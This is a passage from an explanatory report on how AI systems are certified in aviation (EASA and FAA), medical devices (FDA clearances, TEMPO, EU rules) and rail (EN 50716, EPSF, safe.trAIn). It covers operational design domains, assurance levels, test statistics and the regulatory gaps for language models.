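The limits here are invented, but a real ODD would have many rows like these. Werner and colleagues list an EASA objective that the applicant should trace the ODD's parameters to those of the whole system where possible. A reviewer can start with the requirement for daylight operation, follow it to the limit on the sun's height, find the images taken with the sun at each height, and see the errors on those images. This connects the requirement to the data and test results, but not to the weights. mefby notes that EASA calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability.

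The company can also use the ODD to judge its data. EASA wants data to be complete, so that no part of the domain is missing, and representative, so that conditions appear in realistic proportions. If the company divides each of the six parameters into four bands, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, and 50 images of each would mean 204,800 images. Covering every pair of bands from different parameters, such as low sun with wet concrete, takes far fewer. There are only 240 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so 800 well-chosen images could in principle provide 50 of each pair. However, this smaller set may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

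A more serious weakness is that the table can omit a parameter nobody thought of. If few of the training airports had a wide taxiway beside the runway, the network might sometimes outline the taxiway instead, even with every listed parameter within its limits. Werner and colleagues complain that EASA sets objectives for these domains without specifying methods for meeting them. They tried their own method on a collision-avoidance system and produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same task. That is progress, but it also shows that competent teams can describe the same problem quite differently, and there is no agreed test of which description is complete.

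### A domain for a cockpit language assistant

Consider again the language model that answers pilots' questions about their aircraft's manuals. Its developer could attempt the same kind of table:

| Parameter | Possible limit | How the aircraft can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft and manual | One aircraft type, current manual | Configuration record |
| Phase of flight | Parked or cruising | Flight data |
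| Length of question | Up to 50 words | Word count |
| Subject | Anything the manual covers | Only by interpreting the question |
| Information supplied | Enough to determine one answer | Only by interpreting the question |

The first three rows are as good as anything in the runway table, but knowing them helps very little in predicting whether the model will answer correctly. The last two rows matter most, and the aircraft cannot check them with a clock or a database. It would need a system that can interpret the question, probably a second language model with its own ODD.

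The developer could replace "anything the manual covers" with a list of chapters and collect test questions for each, but pilots do not ask questions by chapter. For example, "Can we still go if the left pack is out and it's 40 degrees in Dubai?" involves air conditioning, dispatch rules and perhaps take-off performance. The bands of the runway table also have an order. An engineer who has tested the system with the sun at 10° and 20° has some reason to expect sensible results at 15°, but there is no similar halfway point between two questions about hydraulics.

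Representative data are also harder to collect. EASA's latest concept paper allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. This works very well for a runway detector, because the runway appears in front of the camera whether or not anyone looks at the display. Few pilots, however, will ask an assistant questions if its answers stay hidden. The developer could usefully start by collecting the questions that crews already ask their airline's engineers by radio or telephone, though people may ask a machine different things.

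Limiting what a product does helps more than describing it better. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes, as one of its examples, a pilot aid that suggests radio frequencies. The possible frequencies are on a published list, so a developer can define the aid's operational design domain (ODD) in terms of airspace, radio noise and accents. The paper also includes a more ambitious example, an imaginary cockpit teammate called Proxima.

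### EASA's documents and what they cover

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority they have over decisions, as it explained to Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A runway detector could be at any of them:

| AI level | EASA's description | What a runway detector might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Information automation, no direct user | Record landings for later analysis |
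| 1 | Assistance to humans | Show the runway to the pilot |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Steer towards the runway while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Land with little or no human involvement |

EASA published its first guidance, for Level 1, in December 2021. Concept Paper Issue 02 extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a "first set of usable objectives" that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document in which EASA and an applicant settle a difficult point on a particular project.

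Issue 02 covers machine learning, including deep neural networks. Language models are deep neural networks, but EASA classes them, somewhat oddly, as "hybrid AI", a mixture of machine learning and explicit reasoning, and in 2024 it left that category for later issues. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, puts them in the same category.

EASA published the first draft rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote the draft's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. The draft covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, where a program looks for patterns in examples that have no right answers attached. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI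 in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) will come later, along with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI.

Even if EASA adopts this proposal, nobody will be able to certify a product under it alone. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, has to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that the second proposal was still to come.

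On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). The agency took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper in its current plan.

Proposed Issue 03 covers only "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and so excludes artificial general intelligence. It also opens what mefby calls "a cautious door" to off-the-shelf models such as language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. These positions are compatible if "narrow" describes the system rather than the model inside it. For example, a frequency-suggestion aid has a specific job and a defined context even if it is built on a general-purpose language model.

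This would be a real concession, because the buyer of an off-the-shelf model usually cannot supply the evidence about training data on which learning assurance depends. Approval would have to rely more on measured performance, and the limit on criticality would compensate for the missing evidence. Because the draft rules are based on Issue 02, a company that wants to use a language model will probably have to wait for another round of rulemaking or negotiate its own terms with EASA.

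### Credit for a net safety benefit

Proposed Issue 03 would also depart from tradition by giving credit for the accidents an AI system prevents. Aviation safety assessment has traditionally covered only the effects of failure. Under the proposed "net safety benefit", an applicant who demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one. Mefby reports that the reduction is never available where a failure could be catastrophic, that it cannot take a system below a set floor, and that a dedicated EASA board decides each case.

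For conventional software, dropping just one level, from C to D, removes more than half of DO-178C's objectives. The idea also brings aviation a little closer to medical regulation, which already weighs benefits against risks.

A net benefit is hard to demonstrate, however. Suppose ten million landings would normally include ten runway overruns, and a new alert prevents six of them. Suppose the alert also gives 20,000 false warnings that cause crews to abandon a safe landing, and one in 10,000 of those manoeuvres ends in an accident. The alert has prevented six accidents and caused two. To claim a net reduction of four accidents, the applicant needs to know the false-alarm rate and how crews react to false alarms, and should probably allow for crews who become less careful because they expect a warning.

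For a runway alert, engineers can estimate much of this by replaying recorded landings. The makers of a general assistant would have to show how pilots acted differently because of its answers. The rule therefore favors systems whose effects are easy to measure, which tend to be those that do one task.

### The industry standard, still in draft

EASA and the FAA both expect industry to write the detailed standard, as it did for conventional software. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is preparing it as a single document with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the two organizations were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and schedules a study of reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

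The draft leaves the existing standards in place and adds a process for the part they do not fit, the "machine learning constituent". Safety engineers first assess the system's possible failures in the usual way. If this results in an assurance level above C, the developer cannot use the draft standard. Most of the evidence comes from performance. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which differs greatly from the reasoning of DO-178C.

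Under the level C limit, a runway detector could qualify as an aid in clear weather, when pilots can see the runway, but not as their only guide in fog, because a false outline there could cause a crash.

The draft also excludes language models because it covers only supervised learning. Engineers usually call next-token prediction self-supervised learning, and most language models then go through reinforcement learning. A committee might count the first stage as supervised, but not the second. So even a harmless cabin chatbot at level D would fall outside the standard if its model had the usual training.

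### The FAA's position

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is much shorter than EASA's papers and sets out principles rather than objectives for an applicant to satisfy. The agency intends to work within its existing rules, proceed in small steps starting with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it can. It leaves systems that keep learning during operation for future research, which is consistent with EASA's current refusal to allow them.

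In its roadmap, the FAA warns against personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool, while EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming". This difference could affect safety assessments. If the AI is a tool, the designer and the pilot are responsible for everything it does, but an assessment of a team has to consider how people and software share tasks and hand them over.

The FAA belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its draft rules, along with Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies' leaders will also hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. If ARP6983 is published, the FAA could recognise it with an advisory circular, as it did DO-178C. Until then, American applicants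 have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project.

### The first systems close to approval

According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already applying the first concept papers to certification projects before finishing its rules. It did this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product with a feature that the normal rules do not cover.

The learned systems most likely to be approved first have modest roles. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun alerting as a possible first approval and traffic detection as the next, both within 12 months. An overrun alert warns the crew that the aircraft will not stop before the end of the runway. Conventional versions are already in service, so a learned one can be compared with them. Traffic detection uses a camera to spot other aircraft. In both cases, someone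 can determine the right answer afterwards, and the pilots stay in control.

As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have announced approval of either system or disclosed their assurance levels. Level C or lower is a reasonable guess, since the industry draft covers nothing higher and EASA told Halldale that it is limiting criticality at first.

Cockpit assistants are at an earlier stage. At a conference in Cologne in September 2026, EASA showed ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. One was Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and notice what is uncertain. The company stresses that the pilot still makes the decision and that the crew can follow the software's reasoning. Visitors voted for the winners, so a medal would not mean that EASA had found a system safe.

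Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. If that is right, the only learned software EASA approves before then will be detectors and alerts that only inform the pilot.

### Objections from industry and pilots

Some critics think the proposals are too demanding. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that the cost of compliance could slow development and make the industry less competitive. Nobody can judge this properly until the second proposal sets out the requirements for each kind of product. An early hint of the effect is EASA's observation in Issue 02 that aviation's safety standards were pushing certain applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, whose rules people can read.

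The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical work. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for such work and wants AI in aircraft certified to the same standards as everything else. EASA replies that it classifies systems by their authority, limits their criticality for now, and requires designs that let operators understand a system's limitations and intervene. It has also told other regulators that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

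The pilots and EASA mean different things by "the same standards". If the pilots mean the same evidence, almost no neural network could pass above level D, including detectors that might prevent accidents. EASA means the same level of safety, supported by different evidence. EASA's position is more practical, but a network can meet its requirement for operational explainability without anyone understanding the network's weights, as long as it gives the pilot the information needed at the time, such as how confident the detector is.

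The association's most specific objection is that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop answering or offer "made-up solutions" without telling the crew. EASA's proposals address behaviour outside the intended domain, and a runway detector can switch itself off when the sun is too low. The manual assistant has no such measurement to rely on, so it could invent a procedure and present it as confidently as a real one.

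## Which AI medical devices have been authorised, and on what terms?

The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in June 2026, the first of them from 1995. In September a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total was over 1,500, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put it above 1,600. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis of 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025, of which 76% were for radiology. Only nine devices were for pathology, and none were for psychiatry.

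Scans suit this kind of software because they come in standard formats, hospitals keep large archives of them, specialists can usually agree on what they show, and a radiologist reads them anyway. Most of the devices reached the market through a 510(k) application, named after the relevant section of US law, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

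Nearly all of these devices do narrow jobs, but a few now contain broad models. The Israeli company Aidoc has the best-documented case.

### Aidoc's broad model and its named findings

Aidoc built CARE1, a general foundation model for interpreting medical images, and has since adapted it to particular diagnoses. The first product, which the FDA cleared in December 2024, checks CT scans for three or more fresh rib fractures. It alerts the radiologist to suspected cases and shows a low-quality preview image marked "not for diagnostic use". Aidoc announced the product as the first device of its type to use CARE1.

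Later clearances cover aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), then eleven abdominal and pelvic emergencies such as appendicitis, then four more findings, including a collapsed lung. The results below come from the FDA (2026) and its records of the other three clearances. Sensitivity is how often the software flags a scan with the condition, and specificity is how often it does not flag a scan without the condition.

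| Clearance | Findings | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rib fractures, December 2024 | 1 | 308 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Aortic dissection, May 2025 | 1 | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Abdomen and pelvis, January 2026 | 11 | 1,769 | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |
| Chest and shoulder, early 2026 | 4 | 772 | 94.8–97.8% | 95.9–99.3% |

The studies all had similar designs. Aidoc collected old scans from five or six American sites, kept them separate from its training data, and had three senior radiologists decide what each one showed. For the multi-finding tools, Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, about half of them positive. It used some scans in several tests.

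This is modest evidence by aviation's standards. In the FDA's rib-fracture summary, the software missed 5 of 104 positive scans and raised 10 false alarms on 204 negative ones. Aidoc had set a goal in advance of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. A device that barely met that goal would miss nearly one case in five, which is tolerable only because a missed scan stays in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist will read it as they would without the software.

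So a broad model can reach the market one listed task at a time. Other companies are doing something similar. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that goes beyond triage. It uses a foundation model to detect suspected abnormalities and mark where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). In November a2z Radiology obtained its third clearance for triage of abdominal and pelvic scans, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). In *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025), Innolitics describes the first of a2z's products as a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core", and expects many companies to copy this design.

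### Whether the FDA examined the broad model

The public record contains no test of CARE1 itself. The FDA publishes a manufacturer-written summary of each clearance, and the summary for the rib-fracture tool does not mention a foundation model. In it, Aidoc compares the device with its previous rib-fracture tool and reports that the two differ mostly in "changes in algorithm training process" and in performance. Elsewhere, Aidoc described the change as retraining the older module with an added pre-training layer from CARE1.

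The FDA handled this as a Special 510(k), a quick route for changes to a manufacturer's own device. The agency received the application on 15 November 2024 and decided 26 days later, according to its record of the device.

The aortic dissection tool became the predicate (the device already on sale used for comparison) for both multi-finding products. In May 2025, the FDA's summary described its software as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". The January 2026 summary for the eleven-finding tool described the same predicate as "fine tuned from a foundation model". Aidoc could therefore argue that the new device shared this feature with its predicate and that it raised no new kind of question. The switch from a conventional network to a foundation model had happened in earlier clearances whose public summaries did not mention it.

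The agency's reviewers see confidential material and may have asked about CARE1 at any stage. But all four published texts conclude by describing the devices as tools for incidental pulmonary embolism, which none of the devices is designed to detect. The sentence was presumably carried over from an older application, so every line may not have been checked closely.

Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026; SaMD means "software as a medical device") found only two FDA summaries that used the words "foundation model" by 1 May 2026, both for Aidoc's multi-finding tools. But the consultancy lists fourteen cleared devices that it thinks use such models or closely related designs, and argues that manufacturers choose familiar language to make substantial equivalence easier to show. It is in a good position to know because it helps companies write their FDA applications. Its count is loose,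 though, as it includes a prostate cancer tool that, by the article's own account, runs on an older design.

For the products cleared so far, I think the omission matters less than it might seem. Once Aidoc has adapted and locked the model, the eleven-finding tool can produce only 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of flags. CARE1's only other influence on what the radiologist receives is the choice of preview image. Testing the flags therefore covers most of what matters, because the tool cannot output the results of other unintended functions, as a language model could.

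### What separate tests leave out

Results for single findings do not show how often the whole device is wrong. If the eleven-finding tool checks a scan for every condition, and its false alarms are independent of one another, the chance that a scan with none of the conditions gets at least one false flag is

$$1 - (0.985 \times 0.957 \times \dots \times 0.964) \approx 0.24$$

where the numbers in brackets are the eleven specificities. The true figure is probably lower, because one confusing scan may trigger several false flags at once and some scans show only part of the body. The public summary gives results only finding by finding.

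The test sets also contain far more disease than a hospital sees. Two-fifths of the scans in the aortic dissection study were positive. If a share *π* of real scans show the condition, the probability that a flagged scan really has it is

$$\frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)}$$

where *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Aidoc's summary puts this probability at 24.7%, which corresponds to a dissection in about one scan in forty. Roughly three of every four alerts would then be false. For a condition that can kill within hours this may be a good bargain, but "93% specificity" gives a rosier impression.

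Clearance also does not show that a device improves patient outcomes. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an August 2026 study in which only 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Aidoc's four studies all used old scans.

Companies complain that getting clearance for one finding at a time is slow. Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology company, petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from review when the manufacturer already held a clearance for a similar product. It argued that manufacturers often sell Americans a much reduced version of their products because each task needs its own clearance (AuntMinnie, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The FDA refused, reasoning that holding a clearance "may not reflect that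 a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the device (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). It suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead.

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA first proposed these plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

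Suppose the maker of a triage tool expects hospitals to buy scanners from a new supplier. Its plan might be to retrain the network on 5,000 images from the new scanner, then test it on 280 fresh scans and the original test set. The maker would release the new version only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above stated limits on both test sets. The FDA can judge the plan in advance because it knows what will change, what will stay the same and what result would stop the release.

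A new version of a supplier's language model is much harder to describe in advance. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that foundation models are typically not created for an individual product. The device maker may not know what data went into the next version or which behaviours will change. A plan that only commits to installing whatever the supplier releases would omit most of what the FDA needs to assess.

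The maker's plan could instead be to replace the underlying model, repeat every test and release the result only if it passes. This might be reasonable for a device with eleven possible flags, because the tests cover every kind of output. But for a device that writes text, the old tests sample only a small part of what the new model might write, and could miss its worst new mistakes. Keeping the old version until a new review is safer, if the supplier allows it.

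Aidoc has not used such plans so far. The database entries *K252970 BriefCase-Triage* and *K253578 BriefCase-Triage* list none for its two multi-finding tools, and the FDA's record lists none for the rib-fracture tool. The company controls CARE1 itself, so no outside supplier can change it without warning.

### Generative devices: designations and a pilot

The health department's spokesperson also told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. However, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software with a patient-facing language model. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the FDA does not count that model as integral to the device. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices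 in August, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency still planned to develop a policy. The FDA does not appear to have announced the authorisation of any generative AI device by early December.

This is partly because companies have avoided applying. Dexcom added wellness advice from generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many firms are staying with unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies its requirements.

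Some AI medical devices have obtained a breakthrough designation, which the FDA grants before deciding whether a device is safe and effective. The designation does not let the company sell the device, though companies tend to announce it in terms that sound like approval. It is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and it gives the company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review.

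Two of the designated products draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. Preliminary data for the first, Cognita CXR, suggested an 18% gain in efficiency (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). The second, Aidoc's First Read, received its designation in June 2026 and would draft reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

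Aidoc's earlier method is harder to apply to First Read because the output is text. At 280 scans per finding, testing 100 findings would require 28,000 assessments, though many could use the same scans. For rare conditions, there might not be 140 positive examples. Even with enough examples, a yes-or-no test for each finding would show only whether the report mentioned the right findings. It would miss errors such as placing a real fracture on the wrong side or describing a growing tumour as stable.

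The other special arrangement, the TEMPO pilot, does put unauthorised devices into use. The FDA announced it in December 2025 alongside a Medicare payment scheme for chronic disease, and planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) explains that participants can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, the FDA expects participants to collect data from real use and, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, to include the data in a later application for full authorisation.

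One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with a generative AI voice agent. The FDA has selected the product for a pilot and is declining to enforce some requirements against it, but has not found it to be safe and effective.

TEMPO could nevertheless produce the evidence that open-ended products most lack, because the developer can see what patients say to the system. But some patients use it before anyone has that evidence. The usefulness of the data will depend heavily on whether clinicians check enough of the conversations to notice harmful advice that nobody reports.

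### The European route

Under Europe's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the 510(k), software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. For class IIa and above, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, including its clinical evaluation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Rib Fracture* lists a CE mark for the version of the tool that preceded CARE1.

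The EU also appears to have gone further than the FDA with language models. The German firm behind Prof. Valmed, an assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions from a library of vetted documents, announced in 2025 that it had obtained class IIb certification. Outsiders cannot easily check what evidence the notified body accepted, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and class III devices.

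The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then manage risks, govern the quality of training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The notified body checks these points as part of its ordinary assessment. The Act also has its own version of the change control plan, under which changes that the manufacturer set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

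These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed exempting medical devices from most of these duties unless later EU rules restored them.

The company that sells a device under its own name is responsible for the whole product, including any general-purpose model from another firm. Since August 2025, the model's supplier has had separate duties. It must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, though many open-source models are exempt. For high-risk products, the Act also requires a written agreement in which a component supplier promises the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs.

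The device maker still has to answer for the quality of training data that it did not collect and may never see, because the supplier's documentation need not include the data. A small medical company also has little bargaining power over a large AI developer, for which hospitals may be a minor market.

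## What do rail standards say about AI?

EN 50716, the rail standard, is the only one of the main software standards for aircraft, medical devices and railways that has an entry for AI. The entry is one row in a table of techniques for software architecture, which is how designers divide a program into parts and deal with its faults. EN 50716 neither recommends AI and machine learning nor advises against them at Basic Integrity, the lowest level, but marks them "not recommended" at the higher levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Some older techniques have the same mark, including backward recovery, in which a program that detects a fault returns to an earlier saved state.

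### An entry older than modern AI

The entry comes from EN 50128, one of the two standards that EN 50716 replaced. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 had a row with the same number and marks, titled "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction". It covered programs that would predict and correct faults in a running system, a very different task from recognising a person on the track. In 2023 CENELEC widened the title to include machine learning and replaced the old description with new guidance.

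The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, is slightly less strict, advising against AI only above SIL 1 (Milburn and Erskine, 2019).

| Standard | Lowest level | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 50128 (2011) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| IEC 61508 | Has no such level | No recommendation | Not recommended |

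The mark is therefore a poor guide to what rail engineers think of neural networks, and CENELEC's new guidance is a better one. It describes four problems that CENELEC is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those in development. First, the training data may leave out a situation that later occurs in service. Second, engineers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered, or make up for this with static analysis. Third, a network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, but this makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function. Fourth, because a network relies on correlations instead of causes, a small change to an image can completely change its output.

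All four problems affect a narrow obstacle detector as well as a general-purpose model.

### What "not recommended" obliges a supplier to do

A supplier who wants to use a neural network at SIL 2 has to record the reason in the project's quality assurance plan. The independent assessor may then accept or reject the justification.

Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software*, a vendor's description of its white paper, treats the entry as prohibiting AI in the software architecture at any SIL. This misreads the text, but it may be close to what happens in practice. A justification is much easier to write when it can cite established good practice, and CENELEC found none for machine learning.

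Even if an assessor accepts the justification, it also covers only one row of one table. The supplier still has to develop the network's program and the training algorithm to the required level, and traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. Even if CENELEC deleted the AI entry, the supplier would still have no links from requirements to weights.

At Basic Integrity, the supplier needs neither a justification nor an assessor, so it has a strong incentive to show that a learned function has little effect on safety. This can be difficult even for functions that don't require machine learning. In an EU-funded project on automated trains, designers assumed that the driving module needed only Basic Integrity. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (*Safety analysis for ATO functions*, 2025) took account of independent protections, such as the equipment that stops a train from speeding, and still could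 not conclude that Basic Integrity was enough. They left perception, where machine learning is most likely, to another part of the project.

### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, prA1, which adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. Comments closed on 26 June, and the expected publication date is 25 April 2027.

The draft states that the table of architecture techniques covers functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code and configuration data. A supplier can therefore use a language model to help write software without justifying it under the AI entry, though the standard's rules on tools still apply. CENELEC attributed the amendment to "misunderstandings" about the AI provisions, and planned to include examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. The draft's examples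 of generative AI are all development tasks, such as creating test cases from a requirements document.

The draft changes almost nothing for software that runs on the train or in the signalling. It keeps the same marks and the same four problems, but drops a sentence from 2023 asserting that only industries without rigorous software verification were building AI into their products. CENELEC says it went no further because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work are still immature.

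### The French safety authority's conditions

European rail law can allow a system that departs from EN 50716. An applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised rules, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note from the French rail safety authority, considers how these methods might apply to machine learning. EPSF says in the foreword that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning" and wrote the note to encourage debate, so the note is not a set of rules.

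EPSF would authorise only the whole vehicle or fixed installation that contains a learned component, not the component separately. If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the usual European target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, as in aviation, but an applicant may use a less strict target by showing that this target maintains the country's existing level of safety.

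The note sets four requirements and attaches 16 open questions to them.

| Requirement | One of the open questions |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant can show how accurate each output is within stated operating conditions. | How many tests are enough? |
| Someone monitors whether that accuracy lasts. | Does the component need periodic recertification? |
| Investigators can reproduce what the component did before an accident. | Which data should the train record? |
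| Staff have the skills and tools to judge the output. | Can the component tell when conditions are outside its limits? |

A year later, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues were still asking most of these questions for EPSF in *Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications* (2024). They thought current methods were unlikely to produce a formal proof of accuracy, and assumed the evidence would be partly statistical.

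EPSF's most useful contribution is an example showing that some classification errors are more dangerous than others. A camera system sorts what is ahead of the train into six categories: nothing, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a human for a rock is harmless because the train stops either way, but mistaking a human for smoke could be fatal. A single accuracy figure for all six categories would not distinguish between these errors.

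In the example, the network only classifies the image and a conventional program decides what the train does. EPSF postponed the case in which the model itself makes the safety decision because it considered that more study was needed.

### Germany's driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, tried to build a complete safety argument for obstacle detection based on machine learning on a regional train. RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project* lists 17 partners and a budget of about €23 million.

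The project aimed for the system to be "overall as good as" a human driver. *safe.trAIn*, Zeller's 2025 keynote on the project, translated this into missing about 1% of obstacles. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the project counted failures per encounter rather than per hour. By the usual formula for failure-free trials, 299 representative encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

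The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the target. Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. A detector that misses 1% of these obstacles has one miss per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, it could miss only one obstacle in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 encounters. Comparing the detector with a driver instead would make it feasible to collect enough evidence, provided that the authority accepts the comparison and someone knows how often drivers miss obstacles.

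The safety argument started from a list of 22 known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. For each one, engineers set goals for the particular train, turned them into requirements they could check, and collected evidence throughout development. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) demonstrates the method on a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. For the weakness "lack of robustness", a team might require the marked area to stay close to the true one in fog, then test this on foggy images. Deciding how close is close enough takes expert judgement, according to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), because the effect of a weakness on the whole train may be unclear.

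Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project identified suitable methods for 17 of the 22 weaknesses. They set one aside as irrelevant, since the obstacles themselves will not change much during a train's lifetime (people, for instance, will not evolve). For the remaining four, the project could not demonstrate a solution:

- differences between synthetic and real images
- unreliability in unusual cases
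- the model's uncertainty
- changes in the incoming data over time

These gaps are serious for an obstacle detector because real images of people in front of trains are scarce, so developers depend on synthetic ones, and many of the obstacles that matter are unusual. The project made progress on documentation, data quality and ordinary performance, but it did not show that the detector would handle things that were not in its training data.

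The design also relied on redundancy, combining detectors that use AI with one that does not, and cameras with laser sensors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a 2023 paper on driverless freight trains, calculates the benefit of similar redundancy when the channels fail independently. If two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles independently, both miss the same one only 1% of the time. But if fog blinds both detectors in 5% of encounters, the pair will miss at least 5% of obstacles.

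The project also led to two German standards for AI in rail, neither of which changes EN 50716. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) presented them as milestones, but *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) describes them as project-specific and a foundation for later standards work.
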